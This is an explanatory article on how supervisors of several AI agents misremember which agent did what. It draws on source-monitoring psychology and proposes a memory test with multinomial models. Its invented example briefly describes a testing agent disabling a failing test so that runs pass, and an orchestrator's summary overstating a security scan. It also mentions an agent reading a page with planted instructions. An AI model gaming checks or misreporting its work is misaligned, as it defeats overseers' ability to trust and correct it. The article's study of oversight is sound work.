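# Source misattribution in human oversight of many AI agents

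## Why a supervisor needs to know which agent did what

Source misattribution is a memory error in which a person remembers a statement, idea or action but assigns it to the wrong source. Psychologists have long studied it in eyewitnesses and in people working in groups. It now matters to anyone who supervises several AI agents at once, because most responses to a mistake depend on knowing which agent made it.

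An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, writing files or sending messages. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) used a similar definition when they interviewed 17 software developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They counted a system as an agent if it plans and acts on its own towards a user's goal, which excludes programs that only auto-complete code. A multi-agent system is several agents working on one task or for one person, often in different roles. Often one of them, the orchestrator, assigns the work and reports the others' results to the person. Users no longer have to build such a system themselves. The three coding tools examined in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, can all start sub-agents and run them side by side, so someone who opens a single session may be responsible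 for several agents that she never addressed.

The supervisor is the person who watches, approves, corrects or answers for the agents' work. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report on a 2025 research seminar, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, defines oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks to reduce risk sufficiently. In their account, an effective overseer needs power over the system, access to the relevant facts, self-control and fitting intentions. Which agent acted is one of those facts. Without it, a supervisor who has the power to stop any of the agents doesn't know which one to stop.

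Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers set limits and standing instructions in advance, drafted plans with the agent, monitored it as it ran, and reviewed the output afterwards. They rarely watched an agent live and talked most about reviewing afterwards, and several treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it did. The interviews date from mid-2025 and 12 of the 17 developers worked at one company, so habits elsewhere may differ. Many agents also pause to ask permission, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how a stream of such requests produces "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A supervisor who relies mainly on reviewing afterwards never saw most of the actions she later has to attribute to an agent, so she has to work from the plan, the little she did see, and whatever the agents reported.

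A person can have item memory, knowing that they have met a statement or action before, without source memory, knowing which agent or person it came from. A supervisor may remember that something switched off the login test but not what did it. This is an inconvenience, since she knows that she doesn't know and can look it up. Misattribution is worse because she has no reason to look. It happens when source monitoring, the mental process by which people judge where a memory came from, gives a wrong answer that feels right.

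Developers already report this kind of trouble. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people who regularly run several coding sessions in parallel, and found that they lost track of which session was working on which feature. One returned to a window and could neither remember nor find the instructions given there. In a survey of 16 developers for a second study, 11 found concurrent sessions difficult to track and 15 had difficulty reconstructing the agents' decisions. These self-reports are weaker evidence than a memory test, and they probably miss cases where someone was confidently wrong.

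### Four agents and four errors

In an invented example, one person supervises four software agents for a day. Planner, the orchestrator, splits the work into tasks, hands them out and writes an evening summary. Coder writes and edits the program, Tester runs the checks, and Deployer puts finished versions on the live servers. Together the agents take 100 actions, 60 of them by Coder. The supervisor approves some actions, glances at others and learns of many only from the summary.

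During the morning, Tester switches off a failing login test so that the remaining tests can run. Two days later, the supervisor remembers that the test was switched off but mistakenly feels sure that Coder did it. She withdraws Coder's right to edit test files, which Coder needs for ordinary tasks, and those tasks begin to stall. Tester keeps the same right and switches off another test the following week.

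She can also mistake an agent's decision for her own. Suppose Planner decides that the error log should include customers' email addresses, and mentions this deep in a long message that she skims. A week later she remembers the choice as hers. She won't reopen it, because she believes she has already thought it through, though no human ever considered it. If a colleague asks who decided to store the addresses, she will say that she did, and may well give reasons.

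She may also mistake her own decision for an agent's. In a hurry, she adds a line to Deployer's standing instructions telling it to skip the trial run on a private copy of the site. The release breaks the checkout page, and by then she remembers skipping the trial run as Deployer's idea. An engineer spends the afternoon looking for a fault in Deployer. Her instruction stays in place, so the next release skips the trial run too.

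Finally, the supervisor can falsely remember seeing an action that she only read about in a later report. Planner's summary lists a full security scan by Tester, but Tester scanned only two of the nine modules, and the supervisor saw none of it. A month later she remembers watching the scan finish and, in good faith, confirms the summary to an auditor. The auditor now believes that two independent sources support the summary, although the supervisor's memory came from the summary itself.

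### Does it matter if all the agents run on one model?

All four agents might run on the same language model. Someone could then object that it doesn't matter whether Coder or Tester switched off the test, because the same model did it either way. This objection has some merit. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, point out that when several agents run on one model, it is difficult to tell them from each other or from the model.

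Much of the answer is in the same paper. A language model keeps no record of its own between exchanges, so an agent works from the text that the surrounding software feeds to the model each time: instructions, earlier messages, tool results and saved notes. Small differences in the wording of that text can grow into large differences in behaviour. Two agents running on identical weights can therefore behave quite differently if they are given different text, and a supervisor who wants to change one agent's behaviour has to change the text given to that agent.

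In the invented case, Tester may have switched off the test because its own instructions include a line about keeping the test run free of failures. If so, editing Coder's instructions won't fix the problem. The agents also have different permissions. Deployer can change the live site and Tester can't, so the same bad judgement takes the shop offline if Deployer makes it and leaves a wrong line in a log if Tester does.

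Context builds up separately in each agent. A developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after half an hour or an hour of work an agent "starts doing random things", which he attributed to too much context. Some developers interviewed by Long and colleagues opened fresh sessions, or kept agents on separate projects, because they feared that material from one task would pollute another. Bad input makes this problem more serious. If Coder has read a web page with hidden instructions planted in it, the supervisor needs to isolate Coder and trace whatever it passed on, but agents that received none of it can keep working. Each agent also has a track record, which is evidence of how well its combination of model, instructions and tools performs. Attributing a failure to the wrong agent corrupts two of these records, because the failure is added to one and missing from the other.

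The objection holds in some cases. Suppose ten copies of one agent, with identical instructions and permissions, sort ten similar piles of invoices and all misread the dates in the same way. The fault lies in the model or the shared instructions, and one fix works for all ten. Which copy misread which invoice hardly matters, except for finding and redoing the bad ones. But the supervisor first has to establish that the agents share a fault. Good evidence that it lies in the model would be finding it in agents with different instructions and inputs, and she can't gather that evidence without knowing which agent did what.

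### What counts as one agent

Copies and restarts make it harder to tell which agent did what, even for someone with a perfect memory. Restarts are routine. Another developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found that further instructions could not correct an agent that had gone astray, and that the only option was to stop it, update the prompt and start again. It isn't obvious whether the restarted agent is the same agent as before.

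Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, offer a formal answer. They define the identity of an agent $A$ as the set of its attributes that stay nearly constant over the period of interest:

$$I_A = \Big\{\, a_i : \max_{r,\,s \,\in\, T} d\big(a_i(r), a_i(s)\big) \le \epsilon \,\Big\}$$

Here $a_i(r)$ and $a_i(s)$ are the values of attribute $i$ at times $r$ and $s$, $d$ measures how far apart they are, $T$ is the period, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. An attribute counts towards the identity if its largest change within the period stays inside the tolerance. The formula doesn't specify which attributes to track or for how long, so somebody has to choose. To measure persistence across restarts, they start the agent repeatedly, ask each time who it is and what its current goal is, and compare each answer with the next. A score near 1 means the answers barely change. They also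 found that an agent's description of itself grew less similar to its original one over repeated interactions, so some drift happens without any restart.

Scores like these are useful to someone designing an agent, but less useful to a supervisor, because two copies of Coder could describe themselves in the same words even though only one had deleted a folder. It is more useful for her to have one label for the agent and another for the instance. The agent is the role, together with its instructions, permissions and saved memory, and an instance is one run of that agent. She needs to know the agent to change an instruction or permission, and the instance to undo an action or isolate a contaminated run.

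Suppose Coder crashes at noon and restarts with the same settings. It is the same agent in a new instance, so its permissions carry over and its track record still counts. A correction that the supervisor typed into the morning's conversation is lost unless something saved it, since the model retains nothing by itself. If she also switches Coder to a different model or gives it access to the customer database during the restart, it is safer to treat it as a new agent, because the morning's record is then weak evidence about how it will behave.

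### How many agents people supervise at once

Most people still use only a small number of agents. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 69% reported using a single agent in their current workflows, 17% several specialised agents and 16% several overlapping or coordinated ones. *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* (jellyfishresearch, undated), an analysis of 30 days of Claude Code activity, found that 84% of users never ran more than two agents at once, 11.4% peaked at three and 4.7% reached four or more. Even the users with higher peaks spent over 80% of their active time with one agent running. The analysis counts each session as one agent and leaves out sub-agents inside a session, so the true figures are higher by an unknown amount. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, did count sub-agents for seven of its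 own technical staff. One of them averaged at least 2.74 active agents, and the other six averaged between 1.07 and 1.57.

Heavier use is spreading, though. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), an analysis of usage data from OpenAI's Codex, found that more than 10% of users manage three or more concurrent agents at some point each week. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reported that in early June over 60% of users ran more than one task at the same time at some point in the day, up from less than half in mid-April. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reported that the top 1% of daily users inside the company regularly generate more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, equivalent to at least two and a half agents running around the clock.

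The experienced developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed most often ran three sessions at once, and each developer's maximum on their own machine was between three and eight. One also sent small, isolated jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. The researchers then gave 16 developers an interface for planning, logging and monitoring parallel sessions. The average peak rose from 2.31 agents to 3.25, but the developers' sense of control did not improve significantly. The four agents in the invented case are more than most people run today, but ordinary for a heavy user.

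Anthropic's workforce may show where this is heading, though it is hardly typical. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports from the company's study of its staff that agents began working more hours than humans in March 2026 and worked six times as many by August. Waiting for human input took up 80% of the elapsed time in sessions. Even non-technical employees would need about half the working week to read everything their agents produce.

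No supervisor will read everything that many agents produce. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before any visible failure. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) redefines the supervisor's job as deciding which agents deserve scrutiny. Without a reliable record, a supervisor will base that decision on what she remembers of each agent's past conduct, and if she has been attributing Tester's mistakes to Coder, she will focus on Coder.

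## How memory assigns a source, and why similar agents are hard to keep apart

According to the source monitoring framework, set out in *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993), the supervisor is making a judgement from evidence when she remembers that Coder switched off the login test. She usually doesn't notice the judgement, and remembering feels to her like recalling a fact.

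### How people work out where a memory came from

Johnson and Mitchell explain in an encyclopedia entry, also called *Source Monitoring*, that a memory doesn't normally include a record of its source, so people have to infer it. During an event, people store some of its features: what they saw and heard, where and when it took place, how they felt, and what they were thinking. Later, they recall a few or many of those features, compare them with what they expect memories from each possible source to be like, and settle on a source that fits. If someone remembers a remark along with a hoarse voice and a view of the canteen, it probably came from a colleague at lunch, but if she remembers only the words, it could have come from almost anyone.

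People make most of these judgements quickly, from whatever features come to mind, and don't experience them as decisions. Sometimes they reason more slowly and search for other memories that would support a source or rule it out. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town at the time. People are more likely to make this effort when a mistake would have serious consequences. A supervisor who casually recalls which agent worked on a file may not yet know that anything depends on getting it right.

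The same process produces right and wrong answers. According to Ball and colleagues (2011), errors typically occur when the features that come to mind look more like an average memory from another source. A wrong answer therefore needn't feel different from a right one, although on average people rate their false memories as less detailed than their true ones.

The framework grew out of a narrower theory. In 1981 Johnson and Raye introduced the term reality monitoring for how people distinguish memories of what they perceived from memories of what they only thought or imagined. Memories of imagined events usually contain less detail about sights, sounds, time and place, and more traces of the mental work of imagining. But people can confuse the two when an imagined event is vivid or a real one is vague. Someone who hears the words "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" may later remember hearing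 "needle", presumably because she thought of it at the time. People who hear that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher often remember hearing that he broke it. The 1993 framework extends this reasoning to any set of possible sources, including two people in the same room.

Mental effort is a fairly good cue to a memory's source. In the second experiment of *A comparison of item and source forgetting* (1995), Bornstein and LeCompte presented 66 students with 96 words. The students heard some of the words, read others on a screen, and completed the rest from fragments with missing letters. Afterwards, they were better at distinguishing completed words from the others than at distinguishing heard words from read ones. This cue doesn't help a supervisor decide whether a message came from Coder or Tester, because she wrote neither agent's messages. She has the harder kind of task, which is to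 distinguish between sources other than herself.

### Similar sources

If people infer a source from features, they should make more mistakes when the sources share features. *Developmental changes in memory source monitoring* (Lindsay, Johnson and Kwon, 1991) tested this with four-year-olds, six-year-olds and adults, varying how similar two sources were in looks or sound and in what they talked about. People confused similar sources more often than dissimilar ones, and young children may be especially prone to doing so.

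In *Specific- and Partial-Source Memory*, Simons, Dodson and colleagues (2004) used four sources, the same number as there are agents in the invented case. Twenty young adults heard 140 trivia sentences. Two men and two women read 35 each, in mixed order. Each sentence also appeared on a screen next to a photograph of the speaker, and the listeners had to judge whether the speaker believed it. Nobody told them that a memory test would follow.

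In the test, participants recognised 84% of the sentences and matched 51% of those to the right speaker, compared with 25% expected by chance. A multinomial model, which separates remembering from guessing, estimated the probability that they remembered who had spoken at 0.27.

The listeners made 1,122 wrong choices, and in 56% of them they picked the other speaker of the same gender. Random choice among the three wrong speakers would have produced about 33%. So the listeners often remembered something about the speaker, but it also fitted the other speaker of that gender. The researchers had deliberately chosen voices that weren't very distinctive and photographs that looked fairly alike, and more striking speakers would probably have been easier to tell apart.

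Memories of other events can also contribute to source errors. In *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, Henkel and Franklin found that people were more likely to claim to have seen an object they had only imagined if it resembled something they had seen. The more lookalikes they had seen, the more errors they made.

### Delay and divided attention

Source memory also fades over time. In their first experiment, Bornstein and LeCompte played 80 words to 48 students, half in a man's voice and half in a woman's, and told them to remember only which voice spoke each word. The students were tested immediately, after 30 minutes, after two days and after a week, on different words each time. They were better at recognising words than at naming the voice. Both abilities declined over the week but were still above chance at the end.

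The researchers found no sign that source memory declined faster than item memory. Each test had only ten questions of each type, so they could have missed a small difference. Brown and Halliday had concluded the opposite in 1991. In their experiment, members of a group took turns naming things such as kinds of fruit, and later sorted words into their own answers, other people's answers and new words. Source errors outnumbered item errors by 2.3 to 1 at first and by 3.2 to 1 a week later. Bornstein and LeCompte object that this count ignored new words that people wrongly took for old ones, so it may have understated how much item memory the group had lost.

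A footnote in the same paper may matter more to supervisors than this dispute. It reports pilot tests in which students were asked to remember both the words and the voices. After half an hour, they could name the voice no better than chance. The footnote gives no figures, so it is weak evidence, but the pilot is closer to a supervisor's position than the main experiment is. A supervisor reads messages mainly for their content, and nobody tells her to ignore it and remember the sender.

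A person overseeing many agents rarely gives a message full attention. In *Source memory and divided attention*, Troyer and colleagues (1999) had people study and retrieve words, along with the voice or screen position of each word, while they tapped their fingers or responded to visual signals. The extra task reduced accuracy more when people were retrieving sources than when they were retrieving words. Responding to visual signals reduced accuracy more than tapping did, which suggests that watching several windows may make it harder to remember which agent sent a message.

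Greene, Martin and Naveh-Benjamin (2021), in *The Effects of Divided Attention at Encoding and at Retrieval*, found that doing a second task while studying harmed people's memory for items more than their memory for sources. Doing a second task during the test affected neither. The first result differs from the more usual summary, given in *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*, that poor attention during an event harms source memory more than recognition.

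*Recollection-Based Retrieval Is Influenced by Contextual Variation at Encoding* reports that a second task lowered recognition more during study than during the test. Scores averaged 0.88 with full attention, 0.76 with the second task during the test, and 0.64 with it during study. So a supervisor who reads messages while doing something else will probably remember less of everything. It is still disputed whether she forgets the agent's name faster than the content.

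### Why the content outlasts its source

Recognising a message takes less information than tracing it to a sender. The supervisor can recognise from familiarity alone that she has read about the login test before, but to know who reported it, she has to recall some feature of Tester's message that Coder's wouldn't have had.

People can recognise almost everything they have heard and still name the wrong speaker about half the time, as older participants did in Simons and colleagues' experiment. Twenty people in their sixties and seventies heard the sentences once. They recognised 84% of them, the same as the young adults, but named the right speaker for only 35% of those they recognised. Another 20 older people went through the whole set three times and recognised 98%, but still named the right speaker only 51% of the time.

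The gap between remembering a fact and remembering its source is wider in people with amnesia. For *Retrieval without Recollection* (1984), Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan had two experimenters tell patients with severe memory disorders made-up facts, such as that Bob Hope's father was a fireman. A few minutes later, patients could often recall a fact but not that either experimenter had told them. To check whether weak memory overall explained this, the researchers tested healthy people after a week, when they recalled about as few facts as the patients. The healthy people still remembered the sources better, which suggests that remembering a source takes something beyond remembering the fact.

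Attention probably explains part of the gap in healthy people. Guo, Shubeck and Hu (2021), in *Relationship Between Item and Source Memory*, argue that items and sources are not inherently different. In their account, the item is what a person attends to, and the source is everything around it. To link the two, a person has to perceive the source, judge that it matters, and connect it with the item. A supervisor who checks only whether each message is correct may see the agent's name without judging that it matters or connecting it with the message.

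### Human speakers and text agents

None of these experiments involved AI agents, so the comparison below is inference. It assumes the least helpful arrangement, in which four agents write in one chat window, in one typeface, with their messages mixed together.

| Cue | Four colleagues in a meeting | Four agents in one chat window | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight and sound | A different face and voice for each person | No face or voice, and the same typeface for all | Simons and colleagues: most errors fell on the speaker of the same gender |
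| Place | Each person has a seat | All messages appear in one column and scroll away | Troyer and colleagues: people can remember position as a source, but divided attention weakens it |
| Time | People often speak at length, one after another | Short messages from different agents alternate, and some arrive while she is away | Indirect |
| Wording | Personal habits of speech | Often a similar style, especially on one model | Lindsay and colleagues: people confuse similar sources more |
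| Emotion | Jokes, irritation, an argument | Usually an even, polite tone | The framework only |
| Her own mental effort | She asks, answers and objects | She skims, or clicks to approve | Bornstein and LeCompte: people remember which words they completed themselves |

Text on a screen can support source memory. The sources in laboratory studies are often just font colours or screen positions, as Osth and colleagues (2018) note in *The list strength effect in source memory*. Such features help only if they differ between agents, and in a plain chat window they don't. Avatars and layout can restore some of the differences.

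The evidence on interleaved messages is harder to interpret. In *The Relation Between Source Memory and Aging* (1991), Schacter, Kaszniak and colleagues showed people a video in which a man and a woman read out 40 made-up facts. The speakers either switched at random, reading at most three facts in a row, or took turns reading whole blocks. Older people had worse source memory than their memory for the facts would predict, but only with the blocks. Perhaps blocks offer a cue, such as "the man read the first batch", that younger people use better, and the random order removes it for everyone. If so, mixing agents' messages in one chat window may also make it harder to remember which agent said what. But this is only one interpretation, and a comparison between age groups can't show how much interleaving itself impairs source memory.

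A supervisor may also swap the senders of neighbouring messages. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment by Bellezza and Elek in which people studied pairs of words, with each word in one of four locations. When people later tried to recall the locations, they confused one word's location with its partner's. Two messages in a chat are less closely linked than two words studied as a pair, but if Tester's report appears directly under one of Coder's, a supervisor who glances at both could make the same kind of swap.

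### What roles and labels can add

A supervisor can also use the agents' roles to infer who sent a message or took an action. The listeners in these experiments had no such help, because the researchers paired speakers and sentences arbitrarily, and any of the four speakers could have read the sentence about Al Capone. Agents with fixed roles talk about different things, so if the supervisor remembers a message about test results, it very probably came from Tester. If the live site changed, she can infer that Deployer changed it because only Deployer had permission, even if she doesn't remember the message.

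Roles may also be easier to remember than voices. In *Truth and Character*, Rahhal, May and Hasher (2002) played statements by two speakers to younger and older adults. Each voice was paired with one type of information, for example one with true statements and the other with false ones. Older adults were worse than younger adults at remembering the voice, but did much better at remembering whether a statement was true or whether a person's character was good or bad. People may similarly remember "the one that checks the work" better than a name, though the experiment did not test memory for agents' roles.

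Labels are less certain to help memory. A supervisor can read the agent's name beside a message while it is on the screen, but the name will help her the next day only if she has connected it with the content. *Binding an Event to Its Source at Encoding Improves Children's Source Monitoring* (2017) supports the idea that making this connection at the time helps, at least in children. But people can easily stop noticing a label that is always present. The listeners in Simons and colleagues' experiment saw the speaker's photograph with every sentence and still chose the wrong speaker for about half the sentences they recognised.

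Knowing each agent's role probably helps a supervisor remember who performed routine actions, which are most of the day's work, but may make her less accurate about unusual ones. If she expects Coder to edit files and Tester to run checks, that expectation biases her towards attributing Tester's edit to Coder. Supervisors often have the most reason to ask who acted when an agent has done something outside its usual work.

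### From Tester's message to Coder's name

Tester's switched-off login test is one of the unusual ones. Suppose that at 10:40 Tester posts a short message saying it has switched off the login test, which keeps failing, so that the others can run. Directly above, Coder has reported an edit to the payment page tests and asked for approval. The supervisor is still deciding on Coder's request when Tester's message appears. She reads it to see whether anything is blocked, concludes that nothing is, and returns to the request.

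She now remembers roughly that someone changed a test file, the login test is off, the other tests are running, and it was slightly annoying. Tester's name was on the screen, but she didn't need it to decide anything, so she formed only a weak link between the name and the event.

Over the afternoon she reads about thirty more messages from Coder, several about test files. That evening, going over the day in her head, she thinks of the login test twice. Both times she wonders whether it matters, but not who did it. Reviewing memories this way can contribute to source errors. *Erroneous memories arising from repeated attempts to remember* (2004) found that these errors were particularly marked when people had earlier gone over their memories without considering where they came from.

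The next morning, a colleague asks her who switched off the login test. She remembers a line of plain text, a change to a test file and being annoyed before lunch. She has no voice or face to remember, and no position on the screen that belonged to only one agent. What she remembers fits Tester, but it also fits Coder, and she has read far more messages from Coder about changing files. If Henkel and Franklin's result carries over, each of those similar messages makes Coder seem a slightly better match. She answers "Coder" without being aware that she chose between two agents.

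Slower reasoning might have prevented the mistake. She remembers that the other tests kept running, and if she had asked herself which agent needed that, she would have thought of Tester. Permissions wouldn't have helped her tell the agents apart, because both can edit test files. But the question was casual and the answer came to her at once, so she didn't check. When she withdraws Coder's permission the next day, she can also remember telling her colleague that Coder did it.

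## How to measure whether supervisors know which agent did what

One wrong answer about the login test doesn't show how well the supervisor knows her agents' work. She may be right about almost everything else, or she may say "Coder" whenever she isn't sure. To find out, someone has to ask her about many actions and then separate what she remembers from what she guesses. Memory researchers have done this in laboratories for decades. The workplace test proposed here uses their methods and still needs to be tried on people who supervise AI agents.

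### The procedure

Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2020), in *Source memory for advertisements*, followed the standard laboratory procedure with 122 students. The students rated the credibility of 80 product statements, each labelled as an advertisement or a press release from a product-testing institute. After memorising digits for about ten minutes, they took a surprise memory test that mixed the 80 statements with 80 new ones. They clicked "old" or "new" for each statement, and after every "old" they chose one of the two sources.

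To test a supervisor, an examiner takes real actions from the agents' log, invents plausible actions that never happened, and shuffles them together. For each action, the supervisor says whether it happened. If she says yes, she also names the agent that did it and rates her confidence from 0 to 100. She has to name an agent even when she is unsure, because the analysis needs an answer for every action she says happened, but she can express her doubt in the confidence rating.

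The invented actions show how readily a supervisor accepts that an action happened. Without them, someone who accepts every action would appear to have perfect item memory. The invented actions also have to be believable. For *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people each wrote 40 short solutions to problems, some alone and some with a chatbot. About a week later, they judged those 40 alongside 20 solutions they had never seen. They correctly rejected 82% of the unseen solutions to unfamiliar problems, but only 61% of those to problems they had worked on. A supervisor could similarly rule out an invented action just because her agents never touched the project, so the examiner should set most invented actions in projects the supervisor knows.

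The examiner needs to describe every action in the same neutral style. In the same study, 58% of participants said that writing style could help them decide whether they had used the chatbot, and a supervisor might likewise recognise Planner's phrasing without remembering the event. Content can also reveal the agent, since "ran the payment tests" suggests Tester to anyone who knows the roles. Bell and colleagues gave each source equal numbers of credible and dubious statements so that content did not indicate the source. An examiner can't reassign real actions, but can include as many out-of-role actions as the log contains and score them separately.

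The examiner should also note whether the supervisor approved each real action, had it on her screen, read about it in a summary or never saw it. Even if an agent's name was on the screen, she may not have noticed it. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 58.5% of the people whose text carried an AI label later said that it had come with no source. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) tested memory for six websites, and the scores were so low that they suspected people had paid no attention to the websites. Asking the supervisor at the end whether she usually looks at the agents' names would help explain a low score.

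### Choosing the conditions

A surprise test measures what a supervisor remembers when she works as usual. If she expects a test, she may start memorising the agents' names. Surprise is achievable, since fewer than 10% of the participants in *The AI Memory Gap* guessed that the second session would test their memory. But a test can surprise each person only once. Later tests measure what she can remember when she has reason to try, so one person's first test isn't comparable with another's third.

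The delay before the memory test should match the delay before the decision that depends on the supervisor's memory. Ten minutes is short even for an end-of-day review, and a week is more realistic for an incident inquiry. All participants should have the same delay, including the same number of nights. *Does sleep benefit source memory?* (Berres, Erdfelder and Kuhlmann, 2024) found that source memory was better after 12 hours that included a night's sleep than after 12 hours awake.

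The examiner must also choose between a natural mix of actions, with 60% from Coder, and a balanced mix, with equal numbers from each agent. The natural mix measures how often the supervisor would be right about a typical day's work. The balanced mix is better for testing memory but takes longer to collect. In the invented case, the other three agents take 40 actions a day in total, so collecting 15 from each agent would require at least two days of logs.

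Without the log of agent activity, the test measures how well a supervisor remembers which agent did what. If she can use the log, it measures whether she can find the right agent and how long that takes. A useful combination is to have her answer from memory first, then let her check any answers she likes. The examiner can then count the wrong answers she chose not to check.

### Why the percentage correct misleads

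Suppose the supervisor recognises every real action but has no idea which agent did any of them, and always answers "Coder". She scores 60% on the natural mix and 25% on a balanced test, even though her source memory is zero in both cases.

A balanced test makes it possible to correct for guessing. Let $d$ be the probability that she remembers the agent behind an action she recognises. When she doesn't remember, she guesses evenly among the four agents and is right a quarter of the time. The proportion she gets right, $p$, is therefore

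$$p = d + (1-d)\cdot\frac{1}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \frac{p - 0.25}{1 - 0.25}$$

If she matches 50% of the actions to the right agent, $d = (0.50 - 0.25)/(1 - 0.25)$, or about 0.33. She remembers the agent for about a third of the actions and guesses it correctly for another 17%.

When people don't remember a source, though, they rarely guess evenly. They choose one from expectation or habit, which is called source guessing. Suppose she guesses Coder 70% of the time and each other agent 10% of the time, with source memory still at 0.33 for all four. She now gets 80% of Coder's actions right and 40% of everyone else's. Her average on the balanced test is still 50%, but anyone comparing the agents would wrongly conclude that she remembers Coder's work twice as well. On the natural mix she would score 64%, four points more than someone who remembers nothing and always says "Coder".

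Researchers often count only the items a person recognised, work out the percentage correct for each source, and average the percentages. Berres and colleagues point out that this score still mixes memory with guessing. One reason is that some "yes" answers are guesses. The simple correction has the same flaw, because it treats every "yes" to a real action as true recognition.

### The two-high-threshold model

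A multinomial processing tree model handles both kinds of guessing. It represents each answer as the end of a branching path, with a probability at each fork, and estimates those probabilities from how often people give each answer. Batchelder and Riefer's *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring* introduced such models to this field in 1990. In 1996, Bayen, Murnane and Erdfelder published the version that most researchers now use, the two-high-threshold model. It has one threshold for recognising old items as old and another for detecting new items as new. A person who reaches the relevant threshold knows the answer, and otherwise she guesses.

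Heck, Arnold and Arnold (2017), in *TreeBUGS*, describe the version for two sources, A and B. With Coder as A and Tester as B, its parameters are:

- $D_A$ and $D_B$, the probabilities that she recognises a real action by Coder or by Tester as real
- $D_N$, the probability that she detects an invented action as invented
- $d_A$ and $d_B$, the probabilities that she remembers the agent, given that she recognised the action
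- $b$, the probability that she guesses "yes, it happened" when she can't tell
- $a$, the probability that she guesses Coder for an action she recognised
- $g$, the probability that she guesses Coder for an action she only guessed had happened

For an action by Coder, the probabilities of her three possible answers are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(\text{"Coder"}\mid A) &= D_A d_A + D_A(1-d_A)\,a + (1-D_A)\,b\,g\\
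P(\text{"Tester"}\mid A) &= D_A(1-d_A)(1-a) + (1-D_A)\,b\,(1-g)\\
P(\text{"no"}\mid A) &= (1-D_A)(1-b)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line adds up three ways of being right. She may recognise the action and remember Coder, recognise it and guess Coder, or fail to recognise it and guess twice. For Tester's actions and the invented ones, the equations are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(\text{"Tester"}\mid B) &= D_B d_B + D_B(1-d_B)(1-a) + (1-D_B)\,b\,(1-g)\\
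P(\text{"Coder"}\mid B) &= D_B(1-d_B)\,a + (1-D_B)\,b\,g\\
P(\text{"no"}\mid B) &= (1-D_B)(1-b)\\
P(\text{"Coder"}\mid N) &= (1-D_N)\,b\,g\\
P(\text{"Tester"}\mid N) &= (1-D_N)\,b\,(1-g)\\
P(\text{"no"}\mid N) &= D_N + (1-D_N)(1-b)
\end{aligned}
$$

The model has eight unknown parameters, but the data give only six independent proportions, because the three answers for each kind of action must add up to 100%. Researchers therefore set some parameters equal. *Refining Bayesian hierarchical MPT modeling* (Sarafoglou, Kuhlmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the simplest version, which has one $D$ for all actions, one $d$ for both sources, one $b$, and one source-guessing parameter $g$ that also replaces $a$.

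Suppose that the supervisor's true values are $D = 0.8$, $d = 0.4$, $b = 0.3$ and $g = 0.7$. The equations then predict these answers:

| What happened | She says "Coder" | She says "Tester" | She says it didn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder did it | 69.8% | 16.2% | 14% |
| Tester did it | 37.8% | 48.2% | 14% |
| Nobody did it | 4.2% | 1.8% | 94% |

Among the real actions she accepts, she places 81% of Coder's correctly but only 56% of Tester's, although she remembers both agents equally well.

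In this simplest version, an examiner can also calculate the parameters by hand from the supervisor's answers. The supervisor accepts 86% of real actions and 6% of invented ones, and the difference gives $D = 0.80$. She answers "Coder" for 69.8% of Coder's actions and 37.8% of Tester's. Guessing contributes equally to both figures, so subtracting one from the other leaves $Dd = 0.32$, and dividing by 0.80 gives $d = 0.40$. She names Coder for 70% of the invented actions she accepts, so $g = 0.70$.

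The supervisor's choices of agent for invented actions are not enough to correct her answers about real ones. *The contribution of semantic control to elaborative episodic encoding* rejects this kind of correction because it also depends on how well people detect items. In the example, the supervisor names Coder for only 4.2% of invented actions because she rejects most of them at the first question. Yet she gets 69.8% of Coder's actions right, and guesses account for 37.8 of those percentage points.

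The equalities are assumptions that data can contradict. Berres and colleagues had planned to use the simplest version, but it fitted their first experiment poorly until they let $a$ and $g$ differ. Equal source memory is also doubtful for supervisors, who may remember Deployer's actions better because those actions affect the live site.

### Three or more agents

With more agents, each one needs its own guessing probability. For an action by agent $i$, the probability that she names agent $j$ is

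$$P(\text{"}j\text{"}\mid i) = D_i\big[\,d_i\,1_{i=j} + (1-d_i)\,a_j\,\big] + (1-D_i)\,b\,g_j$$

Here $1_{i=j}$ is 1 if she names the right agent and 0 otherwise. The $a_j$ add up to 1 across the agents, and so do the $g_j$. The formula for "no" stays the same.

With more sources, the model needs fewer of the equalities. Three sources give 12 unknowns and 12 independent proportions, and according to *Coping with high advertising exposure* one assumption is then enough, namely that the probability of recognising items from one of the sources equals the probability of detecting new items. Four agents give 16 unknowns and 20 proportions. The examiner still has to check that the data determine every unknown, because the three-source case shows that having as many proportions as unknowns doesn't guarantee it.

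### Knowing the kind of agent but not which one

A supervisor who remembers that one of the testing agents switched off the login test, but not which one, has partial source memory. Specific source memory means remembering the exact agent. Remembering that a tester did it is enough to identify the agent only if she runs a single tester.

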